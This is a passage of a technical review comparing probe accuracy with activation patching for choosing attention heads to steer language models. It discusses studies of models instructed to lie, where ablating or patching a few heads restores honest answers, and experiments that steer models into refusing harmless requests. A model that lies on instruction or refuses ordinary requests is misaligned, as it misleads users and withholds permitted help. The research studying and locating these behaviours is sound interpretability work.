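The same study reports what may be the closest published figure to the missing correlation. Over all heads, the rank correlation between brain score and patching score averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. Brain score, which measures resemblance to a brain recording, is a much less direct measure of a head's content than probe accuracy, so probe accuracy could correlate more strongly with patching score.

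A similar mismatch occurs outside language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks 324 heads in a model of gene activity by how well their attention patterns match known regulatory links between genes. Ablating the top-ranked heads had no effect on the model's predictions, while ablating 20 random heads made them slightly worse.

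Pinier and colleagues also examined "repetition heads", which attend mainly to the repeated symbols in a sequence. Heads that did this more strongly tended to have higher RSA scores (rank correlation 0.45), which suggested that repetition heads might build the pattern representation that concept heads carry. To test this, the researchers ablated the 130 strongest repetition heads in Llama-3.1-70B and measured the effect on 73 concept heads in later layers.

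| Heads removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in concept measure |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 | +0.026 |
| 25 random heads (average of five sets) | −3.8 | −0.017 |
| 130 heads that attend to the odd symbol out | −15 | −0.060 |

Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the representation did not weaken. The concept measure, which compares how a head arranges the sequences in multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, rose from 0.401 to 0.427. A linear classifier trained on the later heads' outputs still identified with 100% accuracy which of eight patterns a sequence followed.

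The random sets had only 25 heads, compared with 130 repetition heads, because Pinier and colleagues sized them so that removing either group would reduce the log-probability of the right answer by about as much. The match was imperfect, with a reduction of 0.090 nats for the random sets and 0.059 for the repetition heads. Removing individual random sets lowered accuracy by between 0 and 8.5 points, so the 5.5-point drop from removing the repetition heads (11 answers out of 200) is not unusual.

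The classifier also scored 100% after the ablation that lowered the model's task accuracy by 15 points, so its score didn't reflect that drop. The model may still use the concept heads, but need them together with something that the ablated heads supplied.

### Studies of lying

In one early case, a study of lying, probes and patching pointed to the same part of a model. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, instructed LLaMA-2-70B-chat either to be honest or to lie about whether simple statements were true. They trained a probe on each head to separate true statements from false ones under the honest prompt, then tested it under the lying prompt.

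In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy on a two-valued label is still picking up the information, because reversing its guesses would make it 90% accurate. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first works out whether the statement is true and then negates the result, around layers 19 to 23.

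Patching identified the same layers. Campbell and colleagues copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%.

However, these layers stood out because probes failed to transfer between prompts, not because probe accuracy was high. Ranking layers by ordinary accuracy would not have singled them out, because a probe can classify statements as true or false about equally well before and after the reversal. The comparison also concerns layers, not heads. Campbell and colleagues chose the heads by patching alone. They patched all but one of the 320 heads in the five layers, leaving out each in turn, and kept the 46 whose omission from the patch lowered the model's accuracy.

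On the full set of scientific facts, patching these 46 heads made the lying model 83% accurate, compared with 64% for patching all 320. Some of the other heads probably worked against the honest answer. The search used only 50 statements, so a head could qualify by changing a single answer, and a few may have done so by luck. But the set as a whole also worked on other topics, for example raising accuracy on statements about companies from 3% to 72%.

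Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost always answered correctly when asked plainly and incorrectly when told to lie. They searched greedily for heads whose removal reduced lying. Setting 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero reduced false answers to about the model's ordinary error rate. Here too, classification and intervention agreed on a range of layers. For steering, they chose layers 10 to 15 because interventions there mattered and the layers met a criterion of perfect classification, but they picked the 12 heads by their causal effect.

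Neither study shows how the causally chosen heads would have ranked by probe accuracy. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, come closer to connecting the two kinds of evidence. They computed the mean-difference direction between true and false statements in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once for honest prompts and once for lying prompts. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers, then diverged until they were nearly opposite.

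Yang and colleagues next ranked the heads by patching their average outputs from lying runs into honest runs. Patching a handful of the top heads together accounted for most of the change in the answer. It also rotated the direction for true and false statements towards its orientation in the lying runs. Patching random heads barely affected either. The researchers infer that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

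In this case, the heads with the largest causal effects also changed what a probe on later layers would read, but this does not show that probes on those heads' own outputs would be accurate. A head could reverse the direction of truth in the residual stream because its own output carries a strong truth signal, or because it combines with other heads whose signals are just as readable.

### Heads that are both causal and clearly structured

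The clearest agreement comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, in which Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong option. They selected cases in which the passage changed the model's answer from the correct option to that wrong one. They then patched each component with its value from a run in which a neutral sentence replaced the argument.

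Patching most components had almost no effect, but in Llama-3 8B, patching a single head (head 24 of layer 17, counting heads from zero) raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points. Sun and colleagues found one or two heads with similarly large effects in Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 4B. They call these "decision heads".

The decision heads' outputs are also unusually easy to interpret because they form four compact clusters, one for each option. In the Llama head, three dimensions account for 84.5% of the variation. The output moves from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's when persuasion succeeds, and stays where it was when persuasion fails.

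Further patching showed that the model also uses this readable part of the output. Replacing only the three dimensions raised the probability of the right answer by 50 percentage points, slightly more than replacing the whole output did. The probability changed by less than half a point when everything except those dimensions was replaced. In the earlier algebra, these heads have a large separation between classes and a large gain along the same directions.

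Sun and colleagues compared the decision heads with 16 other heads in each model, one from each of 16 depth ranges, and found much weaker clusters in the other heads. Ranking by readability would therefore probably have placed the decision heads near the top of this small sample. Sun and colleagues did not examine the remaining heads, about a thousand in Llama-3 8B, or report probe accuracies for them. A head with weak clusters could also still support an accurate probe, because the probe could use a direction outside the three main dimensions. Quirke did train probes on random heads, and those probes were as accurate as probes on heads chosen by ablation.

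The agreement is probably due in part to the choice of label. The clusters correspond to the option the model chose, whether or not it was correct. A decision head attends to one option and copies its identity to the final token, so its output nearly determines the answer. ITI's probes are trained to predict truth, and a model can represent the truth and still answer falsely, as LLaMA-2 did when told to lie. Labelling examples by the model's own answers might therefore bring probe rankings closer to causal ones, although heads that only repeat an earlier decision would also score well.

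## Whether causally selected heads steer better

Probing and patching select mostly different heads, so engineers need to know which set steers a model better. In direct comparisons, heads selected by patching usually steer better when the steering vector is a mean difference. Their advantage is much smaller with other kinds of edit, and sometimes steering every head works just as well. Many of the comparisons also change more than the choice of heads.

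### Patching against probing in 27 combinations

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made the broadest comparison when they tested Generative Causal Mediation (GCM). They steered three chat models (Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B) towards three behaviours: refusing harmless requests, criticising a haiku that the user claims to love, and answering in verse. They ranked the attention heads in five ways: by activation patching, attribution patching, ablation, probe accuracy (as in ITI) and at random.

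They combined each ranking with three steering methods. The first adds the mean difference. The second overwrites the head's output with a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts. The third, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), trains an edit that makes the model produce the contrasting response. For each combination they tried 10 strengths and 12 set sizes, from 1% of the heads to all of them, which makes 120 settings per combination and 16,200 experiments in total.

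Each experiment used 50 prompts, and Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it received the top mark for the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. The judge agreed with a human evaluator 87% of the time on average.

Over all settings, the mean success rate was 0.40 for both kinds of patching, 0.34 for probe accuracy, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for ablation. Averaging the results separately for each way of steering gives a more varied picture:

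| Way of steering | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Ablation | Probe accuracy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with the average | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained edit (ReFT) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

How much causal selection helped depended on the steering method. Heads chosen by activation patching beat heads chosen by probe accuracy by 0.14 with the mean difference, but by only 0.02 with overwriting and 0.03 with the trained edit. Heads chosen by ablation did poorly overall, but they also beat the probe-selected heads with the mean difference.

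Heads selected by activation patching steered better than heads selected by probe accuracy in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and steering method, tied in three and did worse in six. One of the ties is uninformative because the trained edit never made SOLAR write acceptable verse, whichever heads it used. When steering used the mean difference, the heads selected by patching did better in eight of nine combinations.

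Heads chosen by patching sometimes did much worse than heads chosen by probes. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered Qwen towards verse by overwriting, heads chosen by probes succeeded 45% of the time and heads chosen by patching only 20%. When they used the mean difference instead, heads chosen by probes succeeded 17% of the time and heads chosen by patching 28%. The same reversal occurred in SOLAR, so the best heads for a behaviour can depend on the edit. It is surprising that patching's choices did worse with overwriting, since activation patching itself overwrites a head's output, but most of the overwriting experiments multiplied the average by between 2 and 10, which takes the output far from anything patching tests.

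Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that at least one of their three causal rankings beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in 94% of comparisons using the mean difference, 78% using overwriting and 44% using the trained edit. These percentages somewhat overstate the causal methods' advantage, because a comparison counts in their favour if any of the three rankings wins.

### What the averages hide

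Averaging over 120 settings favors a ranking that works across many steering strengths and numbers of heads, but an engineer would normally tune both and use only the best setting. Ten of the 120 settings also steer every head, so the ranking doesn't affect their results.

The full results for Qwen with the mean difference show how much this matters. The table gives the success rate at the best setting, first with at most 5% of the heads and then with at most 10%.

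| Behaviour | Share of heads | Activation patching | Probe accuracy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Up to 5% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Refusal | Up to 10% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Criticism | Up to 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verse | Up to 5% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Verse | Up to 10% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

When at most 5% of the heads are steered, choosing them by patching has a clear advantage for refusal and verse. With up to 10%, random heads do at least as well as those chosen by patching, although the random heads' average over all settings is much lower. Criticism is so easy to induce that every ranking reaches 100%, so it is little help in comparing ways to choose heads.

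The best results for random heads partly reflect luck. For verse at the highest strength, steering random heads succeeded 0% of the time with 5% of the heads, 98% with 6% and 38% with 7%. These jumps suggest that each size used a new random draw and that one draw happened to include influential heads. An engineer who can score the responses could try several random sets and keep the best, but patching finds a good small set without that search.

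Heads chosen by probes did worse than random ones for refusal in Qwen, both on average (0.20 against 0.25) and at the best setting, possibly because the probes had very little data. Fifty pairs of prompts and responses give 100 texts, and a 4:1 split leaves about 20 for measuring accuracy. Refusals are also easy to tell from helpful answers, and verse from prose, so many heads probably tied for the highest accuracy, as they did in *RealControlBench*.

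The probes also use activations from the last token of the response, whereas steering changes activations at the prompt tokens. Patching scores heads at those same prompt tokens, so training the probes there too might have narrowed the gap.

All these success rates come from the prompts that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used to choose the heads and compute the vectors. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for criticism, and was 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. They tested only the best causal ranking for each model and behaviour on these datasets, so the results don't show whether the advantage over probes carries over to new prompts.

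### Steering towards better mathematics

The gap between the two kinds of selection looks much larger in the COMPASS results. Dutta and colleagues prompted three models to answer mathematics problems without showing their work, and steered eight heads in each. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems), SVAMP (one-step arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (harder problems in algebra, geometry and other subjects).

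| Model | Test | No steering | Heads chosen by probes | Heads chosen by COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
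| Gemma 4 12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

COMPASS raised accuracy in all nine cases, while steering the heads with the most accurate probes lowered it in eight. Dutta and colleagues take this to confirm that choosing heads by probe accuracy can pick ones with no causal effect or a harmful one.

Steering the probe-selected heads may have lowered accuracy simply because the pushes were too strong. Dutta and colleagues tried strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations on these heads and reported the best result, which for Llama on MATH-500 was 23.6%, compared with 42.4% without steering. A push close to zero would have left accuracy almost unchanged, so a search that included weak pushes would almost certainly have found a better result. The result shows that pushes of at least eight standard deviations are too strong for these heads, but weaker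 ones might have helped.

The two sets of heads also come from different parts of the model. COMPASS used only late layers (in Llama, just the last), while the probe ranking covered every layer. A strong push in an early or middle layer can disrupt all the computation that follows. Dutta and colleagues matched the total size of the push when they compared bands of layers for COMPASS, but not for the probe-selected heads.

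It is less clear whether the steering direction also differed. The main text describes ITI as steering along the probe's direction, but the appendix states that ITI used the same mean-difference direction as COMPASS in this comparison. If the appendix is right, the direction does not explain the gap.

A better-controlled experiment compared heads within Llama's last layer on MATH-500, at the same steering strength. Steering the eight heads chosen by COMPASS gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for eight random heads and 40.8% for the unsteered model. Steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%, so both the heads and the direction seem to matter.

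The gap of 3.9 points between chosen and random heads is modest for a test of 500 problems, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Both accuracies come from the same problems, so the gap is somewhat more reliable than these errors suggest. The last layer has only 32 heads, so a random set of eight would contain two of the chosen heads on average, which may hide part of the advantage. On the other hand, the COMPASS score favours heads with large steering vectors, so at equal $\alpha$, steering the chosen heads probably perturbs the model more than steering random ones.

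Unsteered Llama also scores lower in this experiment (40.8%) than in the main results (42.4%), so the gain from COMPASS is either 4.2 or 2.8 points. The baselines differ in the same direction for Qwen on MATH-500 (53.8% and 55.2%) and Llama on GSM8K (65.0% and 66.8%). A second grading pass, which can only change a wrong mark to a right one, may explain the higher figures. The difference is too small to affect the large gains on GSM8K, but it matters for a gain of a few points.

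Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10 points when Dutta and colleagues steered only the top-ranked head and by almost 19 when they steered all eight. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy to 46.8%, well below the unsteered model's.

### A change in how the answer begins

Much of the benefit of COMPASS probably comes from getting the models to show their work again, by starting their answers with words such as "To". On MATH-500, the average length of Qwen's answers grew from 250 tokens to 404. When Dutta and colleagues prompted Llama to reason step by step, without steering, it scored 83.4% on GSM8K and 47.0% on MATH-500, close to its 83.7% and 45.2% with COMPASS.

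The one case where steering the probe-selected heads helped fits this pattern. On GSM8K, it lengthened Llama's answers from 93 tokens to 132 and raised accuracy by 7 points. On MATH-500, steering shortened Qwen's answers from 250 tokens to 56, and accuracy fell by almost 25 points. Length isn't the whole explanation, since the same method made Gemma's answers to MATH-500 much longer and much less accurate.

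The labels may put probes at a disadvantage in this task. The probes are trained to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model will answer correctly. A head that encodes how hard a problem looks could support an accurate probe without influencing whether the model writes out its reasoning. COMPASS scores heads by their effect on the opening words of the response, which is much closer to the change that raises accuracy.

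This result supports choosing heads by their effect on the output when a suitable target is known. But it is a special case because the first word strongly influences what follows. Forcing each answer to begin with "To" would be a useful further baseline. If that worked equally well, the choice of heads would matter less than the choice of opening. COMPASS also tests only the direct path from heads in the last layers to the output, so its success is weak evidence for choosing heads in earlier layers by patching.

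### When training supplies the steering vector

The trained edits in GCM narrowed the gap between rankings, and *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) found a similar pattern in a study of truthfulness and reasoning. To choose heads, the method multiplies every number in every head's output by an adjustable factor and trains the factors on a few hundred examples, with a penalty that keeps most of them near 1. It keeps the roughly 3% of heads whose factors changed most, discards the factors, and trains a vector to add to each chosen head's output.

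The first stage is, in a sense, a causal selection, since it finds the heads where rescaling the output improves the model's answers. Yin and colleagues compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of heads, training the added vectors in each case. They tested Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B on TruthfulQA, on questions about what would follow if a fact were changed (MQuAKE), and on puzzles about family relationships (CLUTRR). The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

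| Heads chosen by | Added vector | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Probe accuracy | Mean difference | 31.9 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 47.6 |
| Random choice | Trained | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Probe accuracy | Trained | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Trained factors | Trained | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Training the vectors for probe-selected heads raised the average by 24 points. Selecting heads by the trained factors instead of the probe ranking added only 1.5 more. Random heads with trained vectors did far better than probe-selected heads with mean-difference vectors, so an engineer who can train the vectors gains much more from doing so than from choosing better heads.

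Still, the choice of heads had some effect. Choosing them by the trained factors worked better than choosing them by probe accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and test. Probe accuracy did better than random choice in all six combinations with TruthfulQA or MQuAKE, but worse in all three with CLUTRR. Choosing whole layers by probe accuracy averaged 67.2%, worse than choosing heads at random.

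Yin and colleagues also trained vectors for TruthfulQA at heads selected for the other two tests. In Llama 2-7B, these heads gave accuracies of 45.8% and 47.1%, about the same as random heads (46.6%) and well below the 58.1% from heads selected for TruthfulQA. For the family puzzles, it hardly mattered which test the heads were selected for. Some tasks seem to depend on particular heads even after training, while many heads work for others.

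These results appear to conflict with those of Wang and Veitch, who found that trained edits at random heads often made Alpaca's answers as truthful and informative as edits at probe-selected heads. Different scoring methods may explain part of the conflict. Yin and colleagues scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice, which checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones, while Wang and Veitch scored the answers that the model wrote. When Wang and Veitch also used multiple choice, the probe-selected heads did slightly better than random ones. They suggest that these heads could be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they don't consider their results rigorous evidence of that.

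The two studies also edited heads differently. Yin and colleagues added the same vector to a head for every input, while Wang and Veitch used an edit whose strength could vary with the other heads in the layer. This flexibility may have let random heads steer as well as selected ones.

### Better readings without a causal test

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose better heads than linear probes did, using a more elaborate classifier and no intervention. For each head, they trained a small network to compress the head's output into eight symbols from a set of 32, and encouraged the network to use different symbols for true and false answers. Two other networks learned which sequences of symbols were typical of each class. A head's score is how well these two networks' predictions separate true from false answers on held-out data.

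Zhan and colleagues steered the top 48 heads along mean-difference vectors in seven Llama and Qwen models, and got better results on TruthfulQA than ITI in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.2% on multiple choice without steering. ITI lowered the score to 24.5%, while their method raised it to 44.4%. Their method improved on the unsteered model in all seven cases, while ITI did worse than no steering in four.

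These comparisons overstate the value of the new ranking, because the method also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly and ITI was not at its best strength. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, Zhan and colleagues tried a range of strengths with 48 heads. ITI's best result was 35.2%. The new heads reached 38.1% with equal strengths and 42.8% when each head's strength depended on its score. About three points of the improvement therefore came from the choice of heads and almost five from varying the strength between them.

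When Zhan and colleagues trained the steering vectors as Yin and colleagues had, the new heads again added little on multiple choice, only 1.3 to 1.5 points in each of three models. But the written answers of Llama 2-7B-Chat improved much more, with the combined score for truth and informativeness rising from 12.7% to 21.4%. So the choice of heads can still matter when the vectors are trained. However, this result comes from one model and a strict judge, which rated only 5% of the unsteered model's answers as informative.

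A nonlinear classifier can find signals that a linear probe misses, and its continuous score probably produces fewer ties than accuracy does. Both could improve the ranking, but the classifier still doesn't measure whether later layers use the signal. Zhan and colleagues' results show that part of ITI's weakness comes from its particular probes, but not how heads chosen by the classifier would compare with heads chosen by patching. The method is also much slower than linear probing, since training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one after another.

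### Steering every head

Engineers don't need to rank heads if steering all of them works as well as steering a few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered Qwen by adding mean differences to every head, and succeeded 94% of the time for refusal and 100% for both criticism and verse. They conclude that steering towards simple behaviours may not require a precise choice of heads, although harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, might.

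But success depends on the strength. For refusal, steering every head succeeded 94% of the time at strength 1 and only 6% at strength 2. Smaller sets of heads chosen by patching worked over a wider range of strengths. Steering 9% of the heads succeeded 86% of the time at strengths 3, 4 and 5. This tolerance helps an engineer who cannot test many strengths, and the averages over 120 settings largely measure it.

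A mismatch in strength also explains why steering every head can look very harmful. When Zhan and colleagues steered all 1,024 heads of Llama 2-7B-Chat, multiple-choice accuracy fell to 17.8%, compared with 28.5% without steering. But they kept the strength per head fixed as they added heads, so the total steering strength grew with the number of heads.

Zeng and colleagues compared intervening on selected heads with intervening on all heads when a system prompt and a user gave conflicting instructions. For each prompt, their method selects heads by direct logit attribution. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25, rather than adding a vector.

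The table averages their results for Llama-3.1-8B over four sets of prompts. "Collapse" is the share of outputs that became repetitive.

| Heads edited | Followed the system prompt (%) | Collapse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – |
| Chosen by logit attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| Chosen by gradients | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| All | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| Random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| All except those chosen by logit attribution | 9.8 | 0.38 |

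Editing the heads that logit attribution did not select had almost no effect, so the method evidently separated the influential heads from the rest. Selecting heads by gradients, which also accounts for indirect effects through later layers, worked equally well, so logit attribution's omission of those effects did little harm in this task.

Editing every head gave the best compliance, by a small margin. Editing only the selected heads reduced collapse from about 1 output in 350 to 1 in 5,000, though it was rare either way. Because heads in Llama 3.1 share value vectors, the method also affects some heads that the score didn't select. The experiment supports scoring heads by their contribution to the output over choosing them at random. It doesn't show that this scoring is better than probing, because it didn't test a set of heads chosen by probes.

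### When a causal location predicts little

A component with a large causal effect isn't necessarily the best one to edit. The clearest evidence comes from research on editing facts stored in a model's weights. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether those layers were also the best ones to edit. According to Wang and Veitch's summary of the result, causal tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer is best to edit to override a stored fact.

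This is a warning for causal selection, because patching can show where a model retrieves the old fact without showing where a new one can be inserted. An early layer may play little part in retrieval and still be a good place to write information that later layers use. But the study concerns permanent changes to MLP weights, and steering attention heads is closer to what patching measures. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as more favourable to localization. A comparable test for heads would involve steering them one at a time and checking whether steering success increases with the patching effect.

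A second warning comes from *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested three steering methods on a wider range of models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, function vectors, relies on heads chosen by patching. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

Each steered model was given no worked examples, and its accuracy was compared with that of the same model given five. At roughly the original settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the model-task combinations. Searching over the number of heads and the steering strength raised this to 52%, but about a quarter of the combinations still recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy.

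The number of heads needed also varied widely. About ten had been enough in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues developed the method. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translating from English typically took 64 to 128 heads, far more than translating into English. So ranking heads by patching doesn't guarantee that a small set will be enough.

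These failures aren't evidence for probing, since Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues didn't test heads chosen by probes or at random. Task vectors, which insert a whole activation without selecting heads, recovered 90% of the accuracy in 35% of combinations. They did better than function vectors at their usual settings but worse than function vectors after the search, though function vectors had more settings to tune.

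The third method, DoLa, doesn't choose heads either. It compares the predictions of early and late layers to try to make answers more factual. On TruthfulQA it clearly helped the original LLaMA-7B and one other model, but made little difference or did harm in the remaining eight. The evidence for ITI also began with LLaMA-7B, and several of the newer models in the COMPASS and REAL experiments got worse when researchers steered their probe-selected heads. An engineer with a new model therefore has good reason to test a few sets of heads on held-out prompts, whichever ranking produced them.
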